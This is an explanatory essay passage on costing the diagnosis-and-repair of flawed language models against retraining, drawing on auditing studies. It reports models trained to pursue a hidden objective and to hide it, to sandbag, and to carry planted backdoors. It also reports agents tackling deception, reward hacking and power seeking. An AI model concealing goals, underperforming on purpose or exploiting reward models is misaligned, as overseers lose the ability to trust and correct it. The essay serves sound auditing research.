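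Accelerator hours, such as GPU-hours, include idle time but don't account for the kind of processor or how well the team used it. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports training one autoencoder on layer 27 of each of two small language models, with the same text and the same ratio of dictionary entries to activations. The first took 116 hours on Nvidia A100 processors and the second took 352, although its language model was slightly smaller. The second run used eight processors instead of four, and spreading a job over more processors often leaves each of them less busy, which may explain part of the gap. Elapsed time alone would be a worse measure because it also leaves out the number of processors. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained autoencoders on two language models of 8 billion weights with the same settings, using one H100 for the first model and six for the second.

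Counting tokens suits work that consists of conversations with language models, but it ignores the size of the model. Processing a token takes about ten times as much arithmetic in a model with 70 billion weights as in one with 7 billion. Training on a token also takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it. Some diagnosis work, such as training an autoencoder on saved activations, involves no new text.

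Measuring compute in dollars lets the laboratory add processor time and API calls into one total. One part of the benchmark study used about 40 H100-hours and $30 worth of calls to OpenAI's models. At an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour, the total is about $130. But prices differ between buyers and change from month to month, so a side could win by negotiating a discount. Dollars still seem the best choice for the main comparison, provided that the laboratory applies one price list to both sides and publishes the hours, tokens and storage behind the total, so that readers can recalculate it with their own prices.

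### A limit of 25,000 tokens

The AuditBench benchmark shows that a limit set in a single unit can miss a lot of spending. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into 56 models and had an AI agent try to identify each one. The agent, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to stop investigating once it had written 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

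The limit didn't count the tools' outputs or the text generated to produce them. The tools that helped the agent most used a second copy of Claude Haiku to write either 20 or 100 test prompts, ran the model under investigation on all of them, and returned the results. Each answer could be 128 tokens long, so a batch of 100 could contain 12,800 tokens of answers. Two such batches could exceed the agent's entire limit.

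Another tool relied on Petri, an automated auditor that holds probing conversations with a model. Before the agent began, the researchers ran about 318 of these conversations with each model, each up to 15 turns long, and had a larger model judge them. The agent could then read the 50 most suspicious. All 16 investigations of a model could share the same conversations, so this compute was needed only once per model.

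The tools for reading internals also used uncounted compute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained and released the sparse autoencoder, and Claude Haiku filtered the autoencoder's output in two stages. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, answered five queries for every token of 50 prompts. The researchers also refined their tools on 12 of the models before the main experiment.

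AuditBench tests which tools help an agent that puts in a fixed amount of effort, and limiting how much the agent writes is a reasonable way to fix that effort. But the limit doesn't measure which tool finds a hidden behaviour with the least compute. If the laboratory gave each side an agent limited to writing 25,000 tokens, both would have a strong incentive to move their work into tools. The laboratory should instead count every call to every model against the budget, including the tokens that an agent reads.

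### What public sparse autoencoders cost

The largest fixed use of compute is training suites of sparse autoencoders that cover a whole model. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, contains over 2,000 autoencoders, counting versions that differ only in how many entries may be active at once. Lieberum and colleagues trained them with more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations.

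Activations take up far more room than the text that produces them. For the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in one layer fill about 100 tebibytes, and the researchers trained autoencoders at three points in every layer. They nevertheless calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. Storage let them retrain autoencoders with different settings, so a good part of its cost went toward finding the right ones. If they had known the right settings in advance, it might have been cheaper to generate the activations as needed and save none.

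Training a single autoencoder takes less compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an autoencoder with 131,000 entries took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours, not counting the compute needed to generate the activations.

The successor suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the release announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of storage, around five times as much as for the original suite, and over 1 trillion trained weights. These figures aren't enough to calculate the compute, which also depends on how many tokens each tool processed.

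Part of the increase came from tools that span several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explain in the technical paper, also called *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), that the computation for such a tool would ordinarily grow with the square of the number of layers, because the tool connects every pair of them. Special code that skips inactive entries made the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, though the number of weights still grows with the square. The researchers also saved compute by building the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones.

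A diagnosis may not need a whole suite of autoencoders. *ScopeSAE* (2026) notes that the compute needed for separate autoencoders grows in proportion to a model's depth, and proposes a single training run that draws on several layers and uses gradients to score each layer's importance. The table lists the compute for one such run alongside the other published figures.

| Source | What the compute produced | Reported cost |
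|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Over 2,000 autoencoders for Gemma 2 | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes |
| Google DeepMind | Autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3 | Over 1 trillion weights trained, about 110 petabytes |
| *Teach the Way It Thinks* | One autoencoder for one layer of a small model | 116 or 352 A100-hours |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | One autoencoder trained on 1.5 billion tokens | About 12 H100-hours |
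| *ScopeSAE* | One run drawing on nine layers of a small model, 100 million tokens | 7.9 hours on one A800 |

The lower rows describe small models and often modest amounts of text, so they are not lower-compute substitutes for the upper rows. The fixed compute needed for diagnosis can still vary by several orders of magnitude, depending mainly on how much of the model the tools have to cover. Some diagnoses, such as those from NEEDLE or a linear probe, need almost no fixed compute.

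### The break-even number of models

If F is the fixed cost of the tools, n the number of models they serve and v the marginal cost of each repair, then

cost per model = F/n + v

Let r be the cost of repairing one model by retraining, and suppose for now that retraining has no fixed cost. The two sides cost the same when F/n + v = r. Solving for n gives the break-even number:

n = F / (r − v)

The numerator is what the diagnosis side has to recover, and the denominator is what it saves on each model.

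Suppose the laboratory requires a recovery of at least 0.8 on each of its 24 copies. The diagnostic tools cost $60,000 to build, and diagnosing and repairing each copy then costs $400. Retraining costs $1,000 per copy, so the two methods break even at 60,000 / (1,000 − 400) = 100 models.

| Models served | Diagnosis and repair, per model | Retraining, per model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $2,900 | $1,000 |
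| 50 | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 200 | $700 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 | $460 | $1,000 |

With 24 copies, each repair by the diagnosis side costs $2,900, nearly three times as much as retraining. Counting only marginal cost, each repair costs $400 with diagnosis and $1,000 with retraining. Both comparisons are accurate, so a supporter and a critic of interpretability could each report the one that favors their view.

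The result is also sensitive to costs that are easy to overlook. If the $60,000 covered only the successful runs and the true total were two to three times as high, as in the benchmark study, break-even would rise to between 200 and 300 models. Any adjustment the tools needed for each copy would add to v. At $300 per copy, the break-even number would double to 200, and at $600 or more, diagnosis would never break even.

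A cheap tool, by contrast, would almost eliminate the problem. If a single 12-hour autoencoder were enough, F would be about $30 at the rental price used earlier, and diagnosis would be cheaper from the first copy. So the diagnosis side shouldn't train tools for every layer unless it expects the extra coverage to save more than it costs. A fair budget would leave that decision to the diagnosis side, since it bears the cost.

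### Should the diagnosis side pay for its tools?

One argument against counting the tools in the repair budget is that they have already been paid for. A developer whose model has a public suite of autoencoders can download them for free, and what Google or anyone else spent on them has no bearing on how that developer should repair the model today. On this argument, the budget should include only v and whatever it takes to learn to use the tools.

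Autoencoders also have uses other than repair, so it would be unreasonable to count all the compute used to build a suite of them toward the repair of one flaw. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen language models, presents autoencoders that the team used to steer the models' outputs, look for redundancy in benchmarks, classify toxic text and generate data for safety training. The team also used them to try to fix two flaws, switching into another language mid-answer and repeating text endlessly.

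The same tools can also be used on one model repeatedly. Orgad and colleagues envisage using targeted repairs for ongoing maintenance, including policy updates and quick responses to new failures. Then n should count repairs instead of models. If each of the 24 copies needed five repairs over its lifetime, the tools would be used for 120 repairs at $900 each, and diagnosis would be slightly cheaper than retraining.

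The main argument for counting the compute used to build the tools is that they may not last long enough to be reused so often. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, then a new suite for Gemma 3 sixteen months later. The Qwen team trained 544 autoencoders, two for every layer of seven models. If developers replace their models every year or so, and every new model needs new tools, n may never reach 100.

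Experimenters also tend to choose models that already have good public tools, because the work is easier. If they then count none of the compute used to build those tools, the result will overstate how well interpretability would do for a developer whose own model has no tools, because that developer would have to spend all of F.

The evidence suggests that interpretability tools carry over well between closely related models, so they may not need rebuilding often. Lieberum and colleagues took autoencoders trained on the base version of a Gemma 2 model, before its training as a chatbot, and used them to reconstruct the chat version's activations. These reconstructions harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than reconstructions from autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues made the chat versions of their autoencoders by fine-tuning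 the base versions, which was faster than training new ones from scratch.

The laboratory's 24 copies all come from one model, so a single suite can probably serve them all, perhaps with some adjustment. However, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of features the model already has, and adds a few new ones that matter less for predicting text. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could easily be one of these new features. An autoencoder trained before the laboratory planted the backdoor might then miss it while reconstructing nearly everything else in the copy.

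Whether to count the cost of tools therefore depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. A developer who already has suitable tools should compare $400 with $1,000. A developer or funder deciding whether to build them should compare $60,000/n + $400 with $1,000, using a realistic estimate of n. The laboratory can inform both decisions by reporting F and v separately and showing the cost at several values of n. If it wants a single figure for the contest itself, it should use $2,900, because it built the tools for these 24 copies and can't be sure that anyone will use them again. Diagnosis would match retraining on 24 copies only if its share of the fixed cost fell to 24 × $600, or $14,400.

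### What the retraining side inherits

Blind retraining doesn't need autoencoders, but it may inherit code that runs reliably on hundreds of processors, general training data that keep the model's other abilities intact, a reward model, and settings that earlier engineers found by trial and error. If we count inherited work in the diagnosis budget, we should also count it in the retraining budget.

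Published accounts make this difficult. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* attributes about 17,200 of its 53,000 GPU-hours to fine-tuning on examples. But those hours went into the model, which both sides in a repair comparison would receive without counting it against their budgets. The retraining side would inherit the knowledge of which settings work and the data produced along the way. These came at least partly from comparison runs and machine translation, two of the items the paper's account leaves out.

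Both sides' fixed costs can go into the same formula. If F_D is the diagnosis side's fixed cost and F_R the retraining side's, the break-even number becomes

n = (F_D − F_R) / (r − v)

If the retraining side's inherited pipeline, data and reward model cost $30,000, the break-even point falls from 100 models to 50. They would have to cost at least $45,600 for the diagnosis side to break even by 24 models.

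Many of these uses of compute are common to both methods and cancel out. Neither budget should include the training of the original model, because both methods start from copies of it. If the diagnosis leads to fine-tuning the model on examples it suggested, that fine-tuning uses the same pipeline as blind retraining, and the laboratory can leave the pipeline out of both budgets. A reward model that only blind retraining uses should be counted in the retraining budget.

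When the retraining side pays a company to have a language model write corrected answers, the price presumably includes a share of the cost of training that model, which is in effect the company's own F/n. A free autoencoder also cost money to train, but its users pay none of that cost. To treat the two alike, the laboratory could estimate what the autoencoder's makers would have to charge for access to break even. The estimate would be rough, since nobody knows how many people will use the tool, but a price of zero is also an estimate of F/n, and it is accurate only if the number of users is extremely large.

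## Counting researcher time

The $400 and $1,000 repairs in the last example included only compute. They also take people's time, and diagnosis may need much more of it than retraining. The labour cost of a repair is

labour cost = hours worked × price per hour

Researcher hours are hard to compare because someone who built the tools gets more done in an hour than someone new to them. The count may also miss a lot of work done before it began. An AI agent may now do much of the job for a few dollars an hour, so the price of the labor is as uncertain as the number of hours.

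### Four teams and one hidden objective

An auditing game at Anthropic shows how much the hours can vary. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes how researchers trained a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models make 52 particular errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

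Four teams, who knew none of this, then had up to three days to explain the model's odd behaviour. The table gives the time each team took to discover that the model had learned about the reward models' errors, after which the rest of the explanation was easy. Elapsed hours count the time when at least one team member was working, and person-hours add up every member's time.

| Team | Members | Access | Elapsed hours | Person-hours | Result |
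|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | 6 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | 4 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | 5 | Conversation with the model only | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

Team 2 had autoencoders and took three times as long as the team without them, so the 8.5 person-hour difference between teams 1 and 3 is weak evidence that autoencoders save time.

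Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. On the first day, a member in New York found the crucial documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others in California had woken up. The organisers moved that person and anyone who had seen the answer into a separate team and let the rest carry on. Another researcher had tried the game beforehand, with the same access and an early version of the model, and had failed after 9 hours. So people with similar tools needed 1.5 person-hours, needed 31, or gave up after 9. Without the New York auditor's result, the case for autoencoders would have looked very different.

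Some of the difference was probably luck. The successful auditor gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which autoencoder entries became active. This was only the second such input the auditor had tried. The auditor still had to go through almost 200 entries, and would have found the right one much sooner by looking at a different word in the sentence. Other auditors spent time on false leads, such as searching for coded messages in the atomic numbers that the model tended to insert into its answers.

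Preparation probably mattered too. The auditor who won in 90 minutes had trained and tuned the dictionary models that team 1 mainly used. Other members of teams 1 and 2 had built an interface for browsing dictionary entries, a system for describing them automatically and a checklist of analyses to run. Marks and colleagues don't say how long this took, but even one person's working week would be more than 25 times the recorded 90 minutes.

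The preparation may not even have been needed. After the game, the researchers entered the same sentence into a simple search engine that ranks documents by meaning, and one of the crucial documents came 20th. The search engine did worse from other starting points, such as an actual recipe containing chocolate, where the autoencoders still worked.

The researchers warn that four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the techniques, and their summary post, also called *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The game is better evidence of how much people vary. Teams using the same tools differed twentyfold, so an experiment with one team on each side could easily measure differences between the people rather than the methods.

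### When the clock starts

In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues limited the testers' hours in advance. The testers, a team of three or four people, had 40 person-hours for a trial game, 160 for the first phase of the main game and 80 for the second. Counting began when the testers received the models. Before that, they could spend as long as they liked preparing and checking their methods.

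This resembles a real test, where the evaluators have their tools ready and the developer wants an answer by a certain date. But it favours methods whose tools people can build before they see the model. The testers didn't use sparse autoencoders because training them for each model would have taken too much time. After the game, the researchers tried ready-made autoencoders from Goodfire, but only on the two sandbagging models, which had started from the model those autoencoders were made for.

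The testers judged two of the five models correctly, a score that reflects the deadline as well as their methods. They did not train on the computer-security exercises, where one model was hiding its ability, and they never trained a model called Yew. Yew was a small, harmless model that the other team had padded with layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger than it was, its mistakes seemed suspicious, and the testers finished 95% confident that it was sandbagging. Later analysis suggests that with time for both pieces of training, they would have caught the sandbagger and become less suspicious of Yew.

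Experience with a tool can matter as much as access to it. In the first phase, the testers' linear probes correctly indicated deception in the other sandbagging model across many tasks. But the testers didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and their report named that model as the only one fit to deploy. The researchers later judged that looking more closely at which words set off the probes would have made the testers more confident, though not certain. A team that had used such probes for years might have made better use of the same 160 hours.

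The obvious remedy for the laboratory with 24 flawed copies is to start counting time earlier. Time spent building a tool or learning to use one is a fixed cost, like the compute used to train it. Suppose two people spend four weeks preparing an interface for the diagnosis side. At $150 an hour, their 320 hours cost $48,000, or $2,000 for each of the 24 copies. The retraining side should log the time it spends on its pipeline in the same way. Neither side needs to count the years its members spent learning their trade, but the laboratory should report their experience, because counting hours can't equalise it.

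### What an agent-hour costs

An AI agent can do many of a researcher's jobs, including reading autoencoder entries and launching training runs. If experimenters counted only human hours, either side could hand its work to agents and report almost no labour. It makes more sense to count agents' work as labour with a different price.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), give hourly prices for AI agents and human researchers. They had agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against failures such as deception and sycophancy, and compared the results with ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year. Running the language model behind an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

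Those prices are for different kinds of work. A researcher had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and learned from every score. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, but Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because of these differences. The agents' labour was still less expensive, at most $960 in inference for five agents over 48 hours, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

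The $4 also leaves out the cost of the processors on which the agents trained their models. Each attempt took about half an hour on an Nvidia H200. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about $22 per agent-hour, including such compute. Its agents ran on an earlier model and did different experiments, so the $18 difference isn't a measure of the compute alone. An experimenter who counts GPU-hours separately should use a price like the $4, because adding $22 would count the processors twice.

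### Seven days against 800 hours

Wen and colleagues also give a clear example of an unequal match between people and agents. The problem was how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Their score works like recovery. It is 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

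Two researchers spent 7 days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents then worked a combined 800 hours over 5 days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

The size of the gap depends on whether the budgets are measured in hours or dollars. If both researchers worked eight hours a day throughout, they spent 112 hours, and the agents had seven times as many. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the researchers' time would cost $16,800, close to what the agents cost. The human total leaves out compute, so the two budgets might have been even closer, or the humans' might have been larger.

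Equal spending would not have made the comparison fair, because the humans and the agents had different tasks. The humans adjusted existing methods to provide a baseline. The agents started with the humans' code and could invent new methods. They could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, a form of tuning effort that neither hours nor dollars measure well.

The agents' bill also left out human work. The researchers designed the test problems, put considerable effort into making them hard to cheat on, and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Nine agents without assigned directions improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, so this guidance helped. People also had to find out whether the agents' ideas were useful elsewhere. When the researchers tried one of the better ideas on a production model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They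 suspect they failed to adapt the idea properly, in which case it needed even more human time.

Wen and colleagues say they need far less time to understand and check the agents' solutions than to propose such solutions themselves. That is plausible for ideas with a clear numerical score. A diagnosis may take longer to check, because an agent can give a convincing but wrong explanation of the flaw.

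Human teams now use AI assistants too, and experimenters have tried to limit this in different ways. In the hidden-objective game, auditors could use Claude 3 models to write code and brainstorm, as a human research assistant might help, but not to process large numbers of inputs. Chen and colleagues let their researchers use AI to search for papers and write up an idea, as long as the idea was their own. The sandbagging testers used agents to read and compare transcripts, and one agent confidently accused a harmless model. Such limits are hard to enforce and soon look artificial. The laboratory could instead allow any assistant, and count the tokens each side uses and the time its members spend sorting good advice from bad toward that side's budget.

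### How the price of labour changes the winner

To add labour to the laboratory's example, suppose diagnosing and repairing one copy takes 6 hours of work and retraining one takes 1 hour. Compute still costs $400 for the repair and $1,000 for the retraining. The example leaves out fixed costs for now.

| Marginal cost per copy | Diagnosis | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $400 | $1,000 |
| Labour | 6 hours | 1 hour |
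| Total with labour at $150 an hour | $1,300 | $1,150 |
| Total with labour at $4 an hour | $424 | $1,004 |

Retraining is $150 cheaper than diagnosis when human researchers do the work, but when agents do the same work, diagnosis costs less than half as much as retraining.

The ranking changes at the price where diagnosis's extra labour costs exactly what it saves in compute. If w is the price of an hour, then

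400 + 6w = 1,000 + w

and w = 600 / 5 = $120. Diagnosis has the lower marginal cost below $120 an hour, and retraining has it above. Since $150 isn't much higher than $120, a modest change in salaries could also reverse the result.

This assumes that an agent needs the same number of hours as a person, which it may not. But at $4 an hour, diagnosis would stay cheaper than retraining even if agents were much slower than people. If agents took k times as long as people on both jobs, diagnosis would cost 400 + 24k and retraining 1,000 + 4k, which are equal only at k = 30. An agent would then spend 180 hours on each diagnosis, so the delay might become a problem for a developer before the cost did.

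Human supervision matters more. When agents do the work, diagnosis is $580 cheaper than retraining, which would pay for just under four hours of a person's time at $150 an hour. If checking a diagnosis takes a person four hours longer than checking a retrained model, retraining becomes cheaper again. An experiment that uses agents should therefore log every hour that people spend instructing them, restarting them and reading their reports.

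Six hours per diagnosis may also be an underestimate. The sandbagging testers had 240 person-hours for the five models in the main game, or 48 for each, and misclassified three of the models. At 48 hours, a diagnosis would cost $7,600 with human labour and $592 with agents, assuming agents took the same time.

The price of labour also affects how soon the $60,000 of diagnostic tools pay for themselves. With agents, diagnosis saves $580 per model, so the tools break even after 60,000 / 580, or about 103 models. With people at $150 an hour, each diagnosis costs more than retraining, so the tools never pay for themselves. Agents might also reduce the $60,000 if they can build some of the tools.

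### Three rules for matching labour

The laboratory could give both sides equal hours, give them equal dollars, or set separate caps on labour and compute. The table applies each rule to the 24 copies. It assumes that every attempted repair succeeds, so the results depend only on how many copies each side can repair within its budget.

| Rule | Budget for each side | Repairs by diagnosis | Repairs by retraining |
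|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 72 hours, unlimited compute | 12 | 24 |
| Equal dollars, labour at $150 | $24,000 | 18 | 20 |
| Equal dollars, labour at $4 | $24,000 | 24 | 23 |
| Separate caps | 72 hours and $12,000 of compute | 12 | 12 |

*Equal hours* favours the side that can use compute in place of researcher time. Retraining repairs all 24 copies in only 24 of its 72 hours, but it spends $24,000 on compute, while diagnosis spends $4,800. The rule is easy to explain and may suit a group with a large computing cluster and few researchers. But without a limit on compute, the retraining side could run a thousand training jobs overnight and count only an hour of work. Hours also aren't comparable if one side uses people and the other uses agents, because an agent can work all night and run in many copies.

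*Equal dollars* lets each side divide its money between people and machines as it chooses. This is closer to the decision a developer faces, and it favours whichever method makes better use of the cheaper resource. Its weakness is that the result depends on the assumed price of labour. In the table, diagnosis loses by two copies at one price and wins by one at the other. Using one rate for everybody also hides differences in skill. If an expert and a novice both count as $150 an hour, the expert's method will look cheaper because of the expert's skill. Using actual salaries reduces this problem, but salaries also reflect where people live and how well they negotiate.

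*Separate caps* prevent either side from trading compute for researcher hours, or hours for compute. They suit an organisation that can't hire another interpretability researcher this month at any price. But they can waste resources. Once both sides have repaired 12 copies, diagnosis has $7,200 of compute left but no hours, and retraining has 60 hours left but no compute. The experimenters also decide the winner, perhaps without meaning to, when they set the caps. Doubling the hours to 144 would let diagnosis repair all 24 copies while retraining stayed at 12. Doubling the compute instead would do the reverse.

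As with compute alone, equal dollars seems the best rule for the main comparison, as long as the laboratory reports the human hours, agent-hours and compute behind each total. It should also publish the price at which the ranking changes, $120 in this example, so that readers can compare it with local conditions. The dollar budget should be paired with a cap on elapsed time, since a repair that takes agents six months doesn't help a developer who has to release a model next week.

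### Putting the same people on both sides

None of these rules accounts for one team being better than the other. One remedy is a crossover design, in which the same people use both methods on different flaws. Suppose the laboratory divides its researchers into two groups. Group 1 diagnoses the first 12 copies and retrains the other 12, while group 2 retrains the first 12 and diagnoses the others. The numbers of successful repairs might be as follows.

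| | First 12 copies | Other 12 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Diagnosis: 9 | Retraining: 10 |
| Group 2 | Retraining: 5 | Diagnosis: 8 |

These results come from assuming that group 1 always repairs three more copies than group 2, that practice adds two repairs in the second half, and that diagnosis adds one. An ordinary contest would have stopped after the first half, with diagnosis ahead 9 to 5. In the crossover, diagnosis leads 17 to 15 overall, or by one repair per group, which matches its assumed advantage. The difference in skill cancels because each group contributes to both totals. Practice cancels because each method has one turn in each half. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets of copies would cancel for the same reason.

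A lesson from one method that helps with the other doesn't cancel. Suppose that by diagnosing 12 copies, group 1 learns what sort of flaw the laboratory tends to plant, and that this raises its retraining score from 10 to 12. The totals are now 17 each, and the advantage of diagnosis has disappeared because the diagnoses were informative. If retraining first helped group 2's diagnoses just as much, the two effects would cancel, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

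The sandbagging game had a similar problem, although its organisers weren't attempting a crossover. The same testers examined the same five models in two phases, first without training them and then with training allowed. They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Nobody told them their results in between, but they had already spent up to 160 hours on those models before the second phase, so the improvement can't safely be credited to training alone. Similarly, once an auditor in Anthropic's game had seen the answer, the organisers could only move that person to another team.

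The laboratory can reduce such learning by never giving a group the same flaw twice and by putting three flaw families in each half, so that experience with one trigger phrase doesn't help with another later. It can also report the first half separately. Those results aren't affected by lessons from the other method, but they are still affected by the difference in skill, so a large disagreement between the first half and the whole would be a warning.

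In a crossover, the same people use both methods, but this doesn't make them equally familiar with each. If the auditor who found the hidden objective in 90 minutes took part, that person would still know the diagnostic tools unusually well. The fairest participants would be people with similar experience of both methods, who may be hard to find. Otherwise, everyone could practise each method on spare models until they reached a set standard, and the laboratory could report how long that took.

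Agents make the design much easier. Chen and colleagues' agents began each attempt in a fresh session, with only a file of notes carried over from earlier attempts. If the experimenter withholds the notes, the agent has the same abilities but no memory of the last flaw. The same agent model could then attempt all 24 copies by both methods, giving a direct comparison for every flaw.

The two sets of agents would have to work without access to each other's findings. In one test of Chen and colleagues' system, agents that couldn't read one another's results closed 17% of the gap to perfect scores, compared with 23% for agents that could, though each figure came from a single run. Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee equal skill either. For any one failure, Chen and colleagues' agents mostly settled on the training method that dominated the published literature. An agent trained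 on far more papers about fine-tuning than about autoencoders may be better at retraining than at diagnosis, so the laboratory should repeat at least a few of the repairs with people.

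## Tuning effort and selection among attempts

AI agents also make it easy to attempt the same repair many times. Suppose each training run uses the same resources on both sides, but one side makes 10 runs with different settings, the other makes 100, and each submits its best result. The side with 100 runs then has ten times the budget. It has searched more widely, so it is more likely to have found a better repair. It has also had more chances of a lucky score, and that part of its advantage will disappear when someone tests the repair again.

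### How much luck is worth

Every test score contains some noise. If a model can answer 70% of all questions of a certain kind, its score on a random 200 of them has a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points. Training adds more noise, because two runs with the same settings but different random starting points produce slightly different models.

Now suppose a side makes n attempts that are all equally good, and the noise in their scores follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of the n scores will on average exceed the true level by

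apparent gain = σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Attempts | m(n) | Apparent gain with 3 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 points |

The side with 100 attempts will therefore appear about 3 points better than the side with 10, even though all 110 repairs are equally good.

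Equal dollar budgets don't solve this. If an attempt costs the retraining side $10 and the diagnosis side $40, then with $400 each, the retraining side gets 40 attempts and the diagnosis side gets 10. Luck then adds 6.5 points to the retraining side's best score and 4.6 to the diagnosis side's.

### What a fresh test removes

The remedy is to choose the best attempt with one set of questions and score it with another. The noise on the new questions is independent of the noise that helped the attempt win, so on average it neither raises nor lowers the score, whether the side chose from 10 attempts or 100.

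Usually the attempts also differ in quality. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation τ of 4 points, and the noise is still 3 points. The scores that a side sees then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over a typical attempt is

τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 16/25 = 64%

| Attempts | Winner's lead on the first test | Winner's lead on a fresh test |
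|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

On the fresh test, the difference between the sides falls from 4.8 points to 3.1. The remaining 3.1 points come from searching, and a developer who searched as hard would gain them too. The comparison should keep those points and count the 90 extra attempts toward the budget of the side that made them.

Once a side learns its score on a test, that test is no longer fresh. A larger test also helps, since ten times as many questions cut the sampling noise by a factor of about three, but each attempt then takes more work to score.

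### Ten failures, about 150 attempts at each

The study by Chen and colleagues, which supplied the hourly prices for agents and people, is probably the strongest published case for repairing models by retraining, and it depends heavily on repeated attempts.

For each of ten failures, the researchers chose an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion weights that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked on each failure. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any score. A monitor checked that the code used no test data and no answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this process until their 48 hours ran out or the scores stopped improving.

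The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark, then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90%, 40% and 10% of three gaps would score 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 47%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall.

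| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in documents) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
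| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

These figures are the best of many noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that taking the maximum biases them upwards. Luck can't explain a score like 82%, but it could matter for one like 26%, because dividing by the gap magnifies the noise. If the original model scores 60% on a benchmark, an error of 3 points is 7.5% of the remaining 40-point gap. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this error.

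The researchers therefore also tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. They then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test of the ones they chose. They used Petri, the automated auditor that also appeared in AuditBench. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

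New questions from a familiar benchmark would have been a weaker check, because they would not have shown whether an improvement carried over to other benchmarks. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked toward a single benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. On three related measures that a team had not worked toward, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

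### What the later attempts added

The researchers also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two failures. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

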